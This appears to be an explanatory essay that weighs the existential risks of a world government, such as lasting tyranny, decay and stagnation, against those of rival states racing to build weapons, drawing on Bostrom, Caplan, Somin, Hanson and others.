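# Permanent Stagnation or Interstate Racing: Which Long-Run Catastrophe Is Worse?

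## The two catastrophes and why they pull in opposite directions

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether humanity would be safer under one government or many. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that only a universal monarchy could end war, because two equal rulers in a quarrel need a judge above them. Kant preferred a federation of free states, and wrote in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally lapse into anarchy. In this century, researchers who study threats to humanity's future have reopened the question, asking which arrangement is more likely to go wrong irreversibly.

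In one imagined future, a world state comes to power after some disaster, and its rulers forbid any technology or form of society they have not approved. People have nowhere else to go, and no richer or freer neighbor shows them what they are missing. A thousand years later, they live much as their ancestors did at the founding. In another, a dozen powerful states remain independent. Each government suspects the others of working on a new weapon and cuts its own safety testing to build it sooner. One state builds the weapon, nobody can control it, and humanity goes extinct.

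The obvious remedy for each future makes the other more likely. Political fragmentation, the division of the world among independent states none of which can command the rest, protects against the frozen world. It would have given the world state's subjects an exit option, the chance to take themselves, their money or their ideas to another jurisdiction. But fragmentation also exposes everyone to the uncontrolled weapon, because it allows an arms race and with it a race to the bottom on safety, in which rivals each cut precautions for fear that another will get ahead. A common authority could have stopped both races, but it would have removed the exit option.

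### Where tyranny and war fit among existential catastrophes

Both futures are existential catastrophes in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or that threatens "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk is realized. A large death toll is not enough to qualify. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show on Bostrom's graph of world population, and humanity's long-run prospects survived them.

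Bostrom sorted these catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity, the point at which a civilization's economic productivity and control over nature come close to the feasible maximum. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never reaches maturity. In *flawed realization*, it reaches maturity, but only a small part of the possible value is ever realized and nobody can fix this. In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. Bostrom thought people today could set this last class aside, since they can do little about it beyond avoiding the other three.

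Tyranny can fall into either of two classes, depending on when it arrives. If a stable global regime blocks further technological change, the result is a plateau, which Bostrom counted as permanent stagnation. If a regime rules a technologically mature world and wastes nearly all of that world's potential, the result is a flawed realization. Bostrom's first classification, in *Existential Risks* (2002), already listed a misguided world government that stops progress separately from a repressive one that presides over advanced technology.

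War appears in several classes of existential catastrophe. It could kill everyone or permanently collapse civilization, although Bostrom expected survivors to rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, unless something specific prevented them. A mature civilization might also splinter into factions that fight one another or use up cosmic resources in a race to colonize space. Most wars do none of this. A war between great powers is usually an existential risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance of existential catastrophe without being one itself.

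The same scheme therefore includes catastrophes caused by too much unity and by too little, and Bostrom acknowledged the tension in a footnote. Without adequate safeguards, coordination strong enough to monitor the entire world population or to censor dangerous information indefinitely would create "its own very significant existential risks", including stagnation under a totalitarian regime.

Bostrom held that the other classes of existential risk are about as serious as extinction. If he is right, the choice between a united and a divided world depends mostly on how likely each catastrophe is. In 2002 he thought that progress stopping was much less likely than sudden extinction, but he gave substantial probability to an advanced world going badly wrong. Someone who thinks a long tyranny would be worse than extinction, or much better, also needs to multiply the probability of each outcome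 by how bad it would be.

### Stagnation without tyranny, and tyranny with growth

Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation includes a civilization that collapses and never recovers. The worry about world government is narrower, namely that humanity survives, perhaps comfortably, but never again makes substantial technological or social progress. Lock-in means that a set of values or institutions becomes so entrenched that it lasts for an extremely long time. The world state imagined above has both stagnation and lock-in, which makes them easy to confuse.

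A locked-in regime can keep growing. Its rulers might fund science, settle other planets and get richer every century while holding the population to the founders' creed. Growth could even strengthen their control if it brought better surveillance and detection of dissent. Competition among research teams inside such a state would not help anyone who wanted to live by other values.

Stagnation can happen without a despot. Bostrom acknowledged that the technical obstacles might prove too great, and pointed out that many regions have struggled to build institutions that support high growth. Progress has stopped or reversed in many places for long periods, and the same could happen in a free and peaceful world.

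Neither condition requires a single government. George Orwell's contribution to the *Partisan Review* series *Future of Socialism* (1947) described two or three vast superstates that could neither conquer one another nor fall to internal rebellion. Their rulers would cut subjects off from the outside world and keep up a continuous phony war, and such civilizations "might remain static for thousands of years". Orwell called this the worst possibility. The Soviet Union, the nearest thing to one of these superstates, dissolved within half a century, so his forecast of stability looks too strong. But his example does show that the number of states is a poor measure of safety, because having several states gives people no way out if nobody can cross a border and no news gets through.

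### World government and the singleton

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines world government as the idea of all humankind united under one common political authority. Authors who fear or favor it usually mean a single authority able to impose its decisions on every part of the world. The political theorist Richard Falk, whom the encyclopedia cites, held that a world government needs at least compulsory settlement of disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some centralized leadership. The United Nations falls well short of these requirements.

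Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a broader concept, the singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would qualify. A moral code that nearly everyone accepted and enforced on everyone else might also qualify, even with no capital city or head of state. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

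All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and cited the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nation states and multinational organizations. That history is weak evidence that a singleton will form, since empires have also broken up into many states. His more worrying claim is that, with good enough surveillance and mind control, a singleton might be perpetually stable, whether or not it was good.

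### The arithmetic of ten states

Bostrom described how a world of many states limits the damage when one of them goes wrong. Competitors may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other governments may invade or intervene. Some of the population may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and flourishing societies abroad may inspire reform or revolution. None of these mechanisms operates in a bad singleton, where "all the eggs are in one basket".

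Other failures affect more than the state where they occur. Bostrom observed that avoiding an arms race or giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to take part, because a single defector could cancel the benefits of everyone else's restraint. Simple arithmetic shows how much the type of failure matters.

Take ten states, each with a 1% chance of failing over some period, say a century. (The chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, if it has not happened already, is its hazard rate.) Suppose that the failures are independent and stay within borders. Humanity as a whole fails only if all ten states do:

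0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

A single world state with the same 1% chance of failure would be a billion billion times more dangerous. Now keep the ten states exactly as they are, but suppose that any one failure destroys everyone. Humanity survives only if all ten avoid failure, so the chance of catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

On that assumption the world state, still at 1%, is nearly ten times safer. The only change is in whether the damage crosses a border, since the states are governed just as well as before.

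Some failures stay mostly within one state, as when a government ruins its own economy, while others, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, may harm everybody. The ten states and the world state pose the same risk of global catastrophe if about one state failure in ten spreads. With two hundred states, the break-even point drops to about one in two hundred. If a world state is as unlikely to fail as an ordinary one, this looks like a strong argument for unity, and Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis would make it stronger. That hypothesis holds that some level of technology devastates civilization by default unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Critics of world government deny that a world state would be as safe as an ordinary one, since no rival would be left to discipline it. If the world state's risk is 10% instead of 1%, it is slightly worse than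 ten separate states, even if every one of their failures is fatal to all.

Independence is the other weak assumption. Governments copy one another's policies, buy the same technology and fall for the same ideologies. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that some common cause brings down all ten states at once. The chance of total failure is then at least 0.1%, far above the 10⁻²⁰ calculated under independence. Correlation also lowers the chance that at least one state fails, because failures that cluster together leave more periods with no failure at all. If the ten states always fail together, the chance that all fail and the chance that at least one fails are both 1%, the same as for the world state.

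Rivalry can change the 1%. If racing pushed each state's chance of a fatal accident from 1% to 3%, the 9.6% would rise to about 26%. If competition instead made governments more careful or competent, it would fall below 9.6%. How many failures spread depends heavily on the offense-defense balance, which is how expensive or difficult it is to attack successfully compared with defending. A state that can shield itself from its neighbors' weapons can survive their mistakes, so fewer failures spread when defense is easier.

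### "One world or none"

The dispute took its modern form within days of the bombing of Hiroshima. The slogan "one world or none" headed The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) on 18 August and became famous the next year as the title of a book. Masters and Way's *One World or None* (1946) collected essays by 17 contributors, five of them Nobel prizewinners by the count of Time's *World War III Preview*, and sold a hundred thousand copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007). The dispute began from a claim by the atomic scientists behind the book that any technically advanced nation could reproduce the bomb, and that no defense would ever be adequate once a single aircraft could destroy a city. Albert Einstein wanted a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and though he admitted to fearing its tyranny, he feared another war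 more.

Others were more wary. Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, described how the bomb had split a peace movement that had jointly supported the United Nations only weeks before. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr worried that without a real world community, a world government would have to rule by authoritarian means. Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb*, already suspected in October 1945 that the danger was less a general breakdown than an epoch "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

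Neither of the scientists' alternatives has come about, since no world government formed and the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange. In 2007, the Federation of American Scientists called the title "quaintly anachronistic" and noted that deterrence had seemed far more reliable during the Cold War than the contributors imagined. It also warned that thousands of warheads remained on hair-trigger alert. Decades of survival refute the idea that rival nuclear states must quickly destroy one another, but they are much weaker evidence about the odds over a thousand years, or with weapons that are easier to make.

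### Longtermists and libertarians

Two groups now make many of the arguments in this debate. One is longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, distinguish a weak version, on which it is among the key priorities of our time, from a strong version, on which it is *the* key priority. Longtermists usually argue that future people matter morally, that there may be enormous numbers of them, and that present choices can predictably affect their world. On conservative estimates, the expected number is 10¹⁴, or about ten thousand for every person alive today. Anyone who accepts this argument will treat even a small chance of a permanent mistake as serious, whether the mistake is a war or a constitution.

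Libertarians highly value individual liberty and competition and distrust concentrated state power. The *cosmopolitan case against world government*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, illustrates this outlook. It predicts that world government would stifle diversity and competition, make emigration impossible, and perhaps end in global despotism, listing these dangers from most likely to most serious.

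Longtermism is about how far ahead to look and libertarianism is about what to fear from power, so an author can be both a longtermist and a libertarian. Longtermists also borrow from libertarians. Barrett and Schmidt, for example, cite the economist Bryan Caplan on how new technology might let dictators entrench themselves. Many participants in the debate are neither. Orwell was a democratic socialist, and Kant's objection to universal monarchy drew on neither school.

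Longtermists don't all support world government either. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice on longtermist grounds, says a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse. It still argues that some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk because it would help with other catastrophes, but expresses uncertainty about how to weigh that benefit against the risk of totalitarianism.

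## The case that world government could become permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defined a totalitarian regime as one that tries to remake human nature, which requires an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media, the army and the economy. Ordinary authoritarian regimes have no such ambition, and Caplan noted that they have often lasted a long time. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, but the main ones were short-lived, and Caplan asked whether this was inherent in the system or just luck.

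### How the old regimes ended

Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. Caplan thought Hitler faced no serious internal opposition and would have ruled for life if he had followed the less aggressive foreign policy his generals preferred. Caplan overlooked the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life, but their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave laborers. The party leaders who removed him silenced public discussion of Stalin's crimes but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 the party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms led to larger and larger changes. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death in 1976 and moved the country toward a market economy.

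Caplan argued that communism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to accept the hardship it caused, not because it did not work. Communist parties held power most firmly while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He thought the Soviet Union might have survived if the Politburo had considered only hard-liners, and that Mao could have protected his system by having Deng killed.

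Caplan admitted there are few cases to learn from. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell together, so he counted the Soviet bloc as roughly one data point.

### Why free neighbors matter

Caplan thought successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Regimes limited contact with foreigners, but news got in, and senior officials were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves.

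Openness to the outside world corrupts a totalitarian regime's future leaders. The regime can protect them by closing the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But totalitarian societies have trouble innovating, and a closed one cannot borrow ideas from abroad. In time its neighbors may get so far ahead that they can overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because its officials would see no better society elsewhere and no rival could overtake it. Stagnation might even help the regime, since banning all change is easier than banning only the changes that threaten it. Caplan thought a few totalitarian superstates like Orwell's could also be very stable, as long as none broke up and left a fragment free to liberalize.

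This explanation fits Gorbachev better than Khrushchev. Soviet policy changed radically within weeks of Stalin's death, and Caplan himself said Khrushchev's turn against Stalinism was perhaps unforeseeable. Successors may also relax a terror because they fear becoming its victims, and that could happen in a world state too.

In a later podcast, *Bryan Caplan on open borders, UBI, totalitarianism, AI*, Caplan said that North Korea's nuclear arsenal might give its dictatorship "near immortality". If a poor, closed country can hold off much richer rivals with nuclear weapons, free neighbors are a weaker check on tyranny than his 2008 argument implies, though they still confine it to one country.

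### New ways to manage succession

Even without outside pressure, a world regime would have to find loyal successors. Caplan did not think better surveillance would help much with this. The later Soviet Union kept its population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The more serious threat came from party officials who were secretly skeptical, and cameras cannot detect private beliefs.

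Technology might help make a tyrannical world government permanent. Caplan imagined brain scans that would expose skeptics and genetic tests that would keep people disposed to critical thinking out of the ruling party. A more ambitious government could breed obedient citizens. Life extension could keep the same leader in power, so that succession rarely came up.

Stephen Clare, who wrote the current 80,000 Hours profile of the problem in 2024, gives surveillance a larger role because it could make organized resistance impossible. He also suggests a dictator could leave an AI system in control of the army and police, with error correction to keep its goals from drifting after the dictator's death.

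Caplan defended the point about life extension in an interview with 80,000 Hours, published as Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off*. Stalin had sponsored research into prolonging his life, and Caplan gave an 80% chance that Stalin would still rule the Soviet Union if it had worked. Robert Wiblin replied that the researcher Anders Sandberg expected life extension to have only a moderate effect, since autocrats often lose power before they die. Caplan answered that he knew of only one truly totalitarian ruler who had lost power that way, Pol Pot, whom Vietnam's invasion removed. Hitler is nearly a second case, and there have been very few totalitarian rulers to judge from.

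New technology can also weaken a regime. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain organize, and Caplan accepted that the effects of future technology are hard to predict. He still expected that technology would eventually provide what stable totalitarianism needs.

### Doomsday as a reason to unite

Caplan expected that any world government would form gradually and peacefully. The European Union had already taken its members perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest, and other regions might copy it and later merge. Governments might also tire of negotiating environmental treaties one at a time and set up a global agency with real powers, which would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

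Fear would push governments in the same direction. In 2000, the writer Robert Wright asked whether people would rather give up sovereignty over their freezers, by letting international inspectors search them for anthrax, or sovereignty over their lives. Caplan quoted the question and called it "best-case thinking", because it ignored what the organization employing the inspectors might become.

He pointed out that totalitarian movements have always justified themselves by some intolerable evil, such as private ownership of the means of production for the communists and the decay of the Aryan race for the Nazis. A campaign to save humanity from extinction could serve the same purpose. In the chapter he asked advocates of unity to consider whether unification might be more dangerous than the threats they feared. He said more bluntly in a blog post for Econlib (2008) that these advocates "could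 easily be paving the way for the greater threat of totalitarianism".

A totalitarian world might not even be good at preventing disasters. People living in terror do not like to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such regimes can mobilize enormous resources against a danger they take seriously. Stalin got nuclear weapons remarkably fast by putting them ahead of everything else in the economy.

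Caplan granted that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. But he thought history showed that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He argued, for example, that many countries grew rich gradually without doing anything special about poverty, while countries that waged total war on it often choked off growth and starved their people.

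The example supports patience with problems that a society can survive and learn from. It applies much less well to an engineered pandemic, which might leave no survivors to learn from it. The example still justifies asking for strong evidence of a deadly threat before building a permanent institution to meet it.

### Losing the exit option

Legal scholar Ilya Somin argues against world government in a Cato Institute essay, but he is not a nationalist and favors a strong presumption of open borders. His main concern is what he calls foot voting, or choosing a government by moving to the place it governs. One ballot almost never changes an election, so most voters have little reason to study politics. People deciding where to live have good reason to inform themselves, because they will get what they choose.

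Under a world government, people could vote but could no longer move to a country with a different government. Somin thinks they would also vote less well, since many Americans cannot name the three branches of their own government and would now have to judge policy for Africa and China. Governments would no longer compete for workers and investment either. Caplan made a similar point, adding that it is easier to see which policies work when different ones exist side by side.

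But nation states themselves prevent much foot voting by closing their borders. Somin acknowledges that a world state might open those borders and let people choose among regional governments. He doubts that it would, since many governments restrict movement even within their own territory. If it did, someone who cannot get a visa today would have more choice about schools, taxes and local laws, but nobody would have a refuge from the central government.

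The absence of rival states matters most if the central government becomes violent. Somin argues that the world has avoided nuclear war since 1945 in large part because governments fear retaliation. A world tyranny with the only nuclear weapons would have little to fear, and might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others.

Somin also denies that the world's problems require a world government. He argues that a few major powers can often handle them by agreement. Each power is so large that the agreement would collapse without it, so none can gain by free riding. He cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which curbed pollution that was damaging the ozone layer, and the World Trade Organization.

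An agreement among a few major powers works well for greenhouse gases, because most emissions come from China, the United States, India, the European Union and Japan, and a few small holdouts would do limited harm. A pathogen is harder to control this way, because a single laboratory in a country outside the agreement could release it. Somin does not rule out that world government will prove the only solution to some grave danger, but he wants people to be much more skeptical of such claims.

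### Would a democratic federation turn totalitarian?

Caplan's historical examples give good reason to think that a totalitarian world state would last longer than a totalitarian country. They provide little evidence about whether a democratic federation would become totalitarian, and none of them began as a voluntary union of democracies. Caplan recognized this gap, and in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book he claimed only "at least a modest probability" that a democratic world government would become totalitarian. He put the chance of lasting tyranny in a world with one country at 25% over a thousand years, which makes it the less likely outcome.

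Somin tries to fill the gap with arithmetic. Suppose that a democratic world government has a 1% chance of falling to dictatorship each year. Somin says that this adds up to 37% over a century, but 37% is the chance that democracy survives:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The chance that it falls is therefore about 63%, which makes his argument stronger than he realized.

The argument depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk of 1%. In results published by Good Authority, the political scientist Daniel Treisman estimated that the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States reached almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century and had dropped below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. At 1 in 3,000, the chance of breakdown over a century is only about 3%. The estimate for Germany in 1932 was 78 times the 2016 American one, or about 2.6% a year. If the risk stayed at that level, a democracy would have a more than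 90% chance of breaking down within a century.

Somin thinks the world's average level of political development is closer to Germany's in 1933 than to that of the modern West. Treisman's research gives him some support, since it found that low incomes and relatively new institutions explain almost all recent democratic decline. A world government founded soon would have both, though after two more centuries of growth low incomes might no longer be a problem. *Why Democracies Survive*, an analysis of breakdowns between 1920 and 2019, concludes that affluent democracies remain very likely to endure. But *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older theories of democratic stability would have predicted backsliding even in the United States.

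These numbers are hard to apply to a world state. Treisman's model includes the politics of a country's neighbors, and a world state would have no neighbors. Also, most failed democracies become authoritarian but not totalitarian. Somin himself guesses that even if a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%.

Defenders of world government complain that critics rarely argue for the claim that union would lead to despotism. In *Some Skepticism About World Government-Skepticism*, Scheuerman (2018) criticizes the philosopher John Rawls for rejecting a world state on little more than Kant's authority. Scheuerman says that sensible advocates of a world state have usually had Switzerland in mind, with extensive lawmaking left to local and regional units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist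 Alexander Wendt argues that a world state would not even have to abolish national armies.

A federation like that would be harder for a tyrant to capture, since its members could resist. Somin replies that federal limits erode in emergencies, citing the growth of central power in the United States, Canada and Australia. All three are still democracies, however, so they are better evidence for centralization than for tyranny. More seriously, member states with their own armies could also defy the central government over a dangerous weapon. Scheuerman notes that some proposals for a loose global order would put weapons of mass destruction under global control, which would recreate the monopoly that Somin fears.

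Refusing to unite might not keep the world safe from a global tyrant either. According to Caplan, Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does, and that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence might subdue all the others. Caplan answered that modern communications would spread any breakthrough too quickly for that. Clare is less sure, and thinks a large lead in AI could let one state dominate the rest by force or threats.

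Caplan also changed his view of how world government would come about. In the later podcast, he said it would probably take a third, fourth and fifth world war. A government that emerged from those wars would be much less likely to start as the democracy he had assumed in 2008.

### The reply that some unity is worth the risk

Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first 80,000 Hours profile of the problem in 2022, accepted much of Caplan's account but not his opposition to political integration. Hilton judged that some increase in global cooperation was probably worth the risk. Clare is more guarded in the 2024 version, writing that institutions with strong enforcement powers "might be needed" but warning that totalitarian actors could capture them. Clare leaves the trade-off open.

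Clare breaks the danger into three steps: a totalitarian regime emerges, comes to dominate much or all of the world, and then entrenches itself. A strong global institution mainly makes the second step easier, because whoever captured it would not have to conquer anyone. He therefore suggests working out which risks need global action and which ones states can handle separately, and designing institutions that restrict people's freedom as little as possible.

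The value of unity also depends on what international cooperation has achieved so far, which Wiblin and Caplan disagreed about in 2018. Wiblin believed that international institutions had greatly reduced the risk of war and might have been essential in preventing one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Caplan could not think of a case in which the United Nations had done much to ease tensions between the two countries. He credited the important arms agreements to direct bargaining between their governments, though he allowed that the World Trade Organization might have done some good. Wiblin remained "fairly pro-coordination".

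They disagreed more about the record than about the immediate danger. Caplan did not think the United Nations was anywhere near becoming a world government, and said he would be nervous only if it seriously took charge of deciding what human rights people have. His argument is therefore a weak objection to another arms treaty or a disease-monitoring agency that members can leave, but a much stronger one to an authority that no state could leave or resist. 80,000 Hours has not argued that such an authority would be worth the risk.

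## The case that a united world would decay or stop advancing

A world government could go badly wrong without the ideology and police terror that worried Caplan, even under decent rulers whom nobody wants to overthrow. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks one will probably form eventually, partly because people seem so eager to decide their future together. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he fears that it might rot, commit civilizational suicide, or stop humanity from colonizing the universe.

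### Why a world government might rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks why some systems improve with age while others decay. Large computer programs decay. As programmers add features and adapt the code to new machines, parts that once worked separately come to depend on one another, and each further change takes more work. A thorough cleanup helps for a while, but the owners almost always end up discarding the program and writing a new one. Legal systems get tangled in much the same way, empires fall, and older firms grow more slowly than young ones.

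A world government could decay like an old firm, with no competitor to take over its work. Competitive industries keep improving even though their firms decay, because newcomers replace the ones that fail. In *Transcript of EP 235*, from The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said most innovation in an industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones, and much less from companies improving. Chief executives have a lot of money at stake and can fire almost anyone, but he and Rutt guessed that only about a third of attempts to turn around a corporate culture even claim success.

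The evidence fits slow decline better than collapse. According to the research Hanson cites, old firms grow more slowly than young ones but are no more likely to die. He later cited a 2023 paper in which Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. But those states had neighbors that could destroy them once they weakened. A world state would have no neighbors, so it might govern worse and worse for centuries without falling.

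Hanson leaves open whether global governance must rot, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent this. One of his readers suggested having a central body handle planet-wide threats and guarantee human rights, and leaving almost everything else to smaller units. That would keep some competition among regions, so the argument is much stronger against a world state that runs everything than against a limited one.

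### Competition and cultural drift

Hanson thinks whole cultures can decay too. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. If one of them took up a harmful custom, its neighbors were likely to replace it after the next famine, epidemic or war. Nobody had to understand what was wrong with the custom. But this process works only if there are many different cultures, the bad ones fail often, and customs don't change faster than failure can remove the harmful ones.

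Hanson argues that all of these conditions have broken down. The peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then elites around the world converged on a single culture. Wealth, health and peace mean that cultures rarely die. The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for big changes in values. Norms now change for reasons that have little to do with whether they help a society last. Hanson calls this cultural drift. Technology and business practices mostly avoid this problem, since one firm can try something new and fail on its own. It is much harder for one person to try a different norm about family or religion when everyone nearby disapproves.

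Hanson's main example is falling fertility. If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would eventually take over. They have been doubling about every twenty years, and at that rate a group would grow about 33,000-fold in three centuries. Hanson expects that they would then grow rich and start drifting too.

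All this drift has happened in a world of about two hundred sovereign states. Hanson points out that governments already follow similar policies on pandemics, finance, schools and nuclear power, because officials belong to a global community and don't like to stray far from its consensus. Political fragmentation is therefore not enough to preserve cultural variety. A world government could still make things worse by suppressing the groups that remain different, which might otherwise replace a failing majority.

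Hanson doesn't have an attractive remedy. Breaking the world into many insular groups would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. Bringing back poverty, war and disease might restore selection, but would obviously be terrible.

A norm can also spread without being good. Selection favors whatever helps a group survive and multiply, which can include conquering its neighbors. By that standard, a free and peaceful society with few children is maladaptive. Hanson replies that people must have descendants if they want those descendants to achieve anything. That is a good reason to worry about a dying culture, but it doesn't show that competition removes cruelty or injustice.

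### The arithmetic of collective suicide

Hanson's second fear is that one bad period under a world government could be enough to end everything. On Overcoming Bias, he compared such a government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when that mood turns suicidal. To reach the age of 83, this person would need about a thousand months in a row without a suicidal one. A world government that hoped to last for trillions of years would have to get through vastly more periods.

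The risk compounds as it did in Somin's calculation about democracy. If the chance of a fatal mood in each period is *p*, and the periods are independent, the chance of surviving *N* periods is:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

A reader tried this with a suicide rate for individuals, 13.42 per 100,000 a year, or 0.01342%. At that rate a world government would have a 98.7% chance of surviving a century, but over 10,000 years its chances would be much worse:

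(1 − 0.0001342)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

The 26% shows how a tiny risk adds up if it never falls. It is not a forecast, because the suicide rate of individuals is not evidence about governments. If the yearly risk started at the same level but halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 97%. The chance of survival therefore depends a lot on whether a world state would get better at keeping itself safe or, as the argument about rot suggests, gradually get worse at it.

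The formula also applies to war. If rival states had a 0.1% chance each year of fighting a war that killed everyone, their chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. A world state could have a small annual chance of destroying itself and still be much safer than rival states.

Hanson's readers objected that governments change course slowly. One pointed out that a new mood has to last about four years before its supporters can win a majority in Congress. The same reader said political moods drift gradually, pulled by various forces, rather than jumping at random between extremes.

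These two objections are less comforting together than separately. Suppose a government is in a suicidal mood in 1% of months and needs twelve such months in a row to destroy the world. If the months are independent, the chance that all twelve months of a given year are suicidal is 0.01¹², or 10⁻²⁴. But if each suicidal month has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.3%. Slow institutions therefore protect a society much better against a brief panic than against a destructive creed that stays popular for years.

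Other readers thought war was more likely to cause mass death. One compared a world without national armies to a person who avoids suicide by not keeping a gun in the house. Another noted that most mass suicides in history happened when a community had lost a battle and preferred death to capture. A third reader answered that a world government would need armed forces to enforce its orders, so disarming the rival states would not get rid of every weapon.

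There is little historical evidence that a whole society would choose to die, and this is the least supported of Hanson's three fears. One reader argued that no suicidal cult has come close to taking over a country. Another cited the 1850s famine among the Xhosa of southern Africa, which followed a religious mania, but the mania did not spread to other peoples and a minority of the Xhosa refused to take part.

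### A ban on settling space

The third fear is that a world government would keep humanity close to home to protect its own achievements. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson imagines a government that has spent centuries managing economic competition, population growth and changes in values. An independent colony around another star could undo all of this, because its population might explode, its values might change, and its industries might outcompete those at home. The rulers on Earth would also lose status.

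The authorities could try to control the colonies instead of banning them, but distance makes that very hard. A message to a colony 25 light-years away takes 25 years to arrive. If even one colony escaped control and began to expand, it could defeat the policy even if all the others obeyed. Hanson therefore expects the authorities to be strongly tempted to forbid settlement beyond some manageable distance.

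*We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* recommends something similar, arguing that if people leave Earth too soon, the speed of light will split humanity forever into competing factions that nobody can govern.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in a 2020 book that space settlement would bring unacceptable risks of interplanetary war and totalitarian government. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that better institutions could reduce these risks, starting with a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency and eventually a federation of planets. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes superintelligent surveillance of distant settlements. If either plan worked, a world government would have less reason to ban space settlement. A supervised colony could survive a disaster on Earth, but it would add little variety if its supervisors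 enforced Earth's norms.

Life under a ban might be pleasant, but for a technologically mature civilization it would still be a flawed realization in Bostrom's sense.

### When better government makes the danger worse

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to Bostrom, Hanson warned against relying too heavily on governance. But for a long time he took some comfort from how badly governments work. They seem to get less competent as they get larger, and many people would resist a world government as illegitimate. He thought a world government built from existing institutions probably wouldn't last long.

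Hanson changed his mind because of futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, governments could manage much more of life over much larger areas, and the future might depend on which goals they were given. He imagines a world futarchy whose goals are to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents happy in the meantime. It might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging while the population dwindled comfortably toward extinction. A futarchy with a long-term goal that ruled out collapse might instead reverse cultural drift, and Hanson can't think of a more promising solution.

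*Dangers of Competent Governance* is more optimistic. It argues that stronger governance would make places with bad goals decline faster and places with good goals do much better, and it predicts that this variation will help humanity adapt in the long run, after a painful transition. But that requires more than one place, because if a single world futarchy chose the wrong goal, no other society could replace it.

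Some readers of Overcoming Bias thought the scenario unlikely. One said that the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and the European Union are getting weaker, and another expected factions to form inside any world government. A third asked why Hanson fears a futarchy with bad goals but is fairly relaxed about a superintelligent AI with bad goals. Hanson answered that any of our descendants would pose most of the dangers people associate with AI.

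### Peter Thiel on fear and stagnation

In Hanson's scenarios, a world government mostly drifts into stagnation. The investor Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, thinks people might choose it out of fear. In February 2024 he told Tyler Cowen, host of Conversations with Tyler, that any list of existential risks should include a totalitarian world government, which he found "at least as scary as the others".

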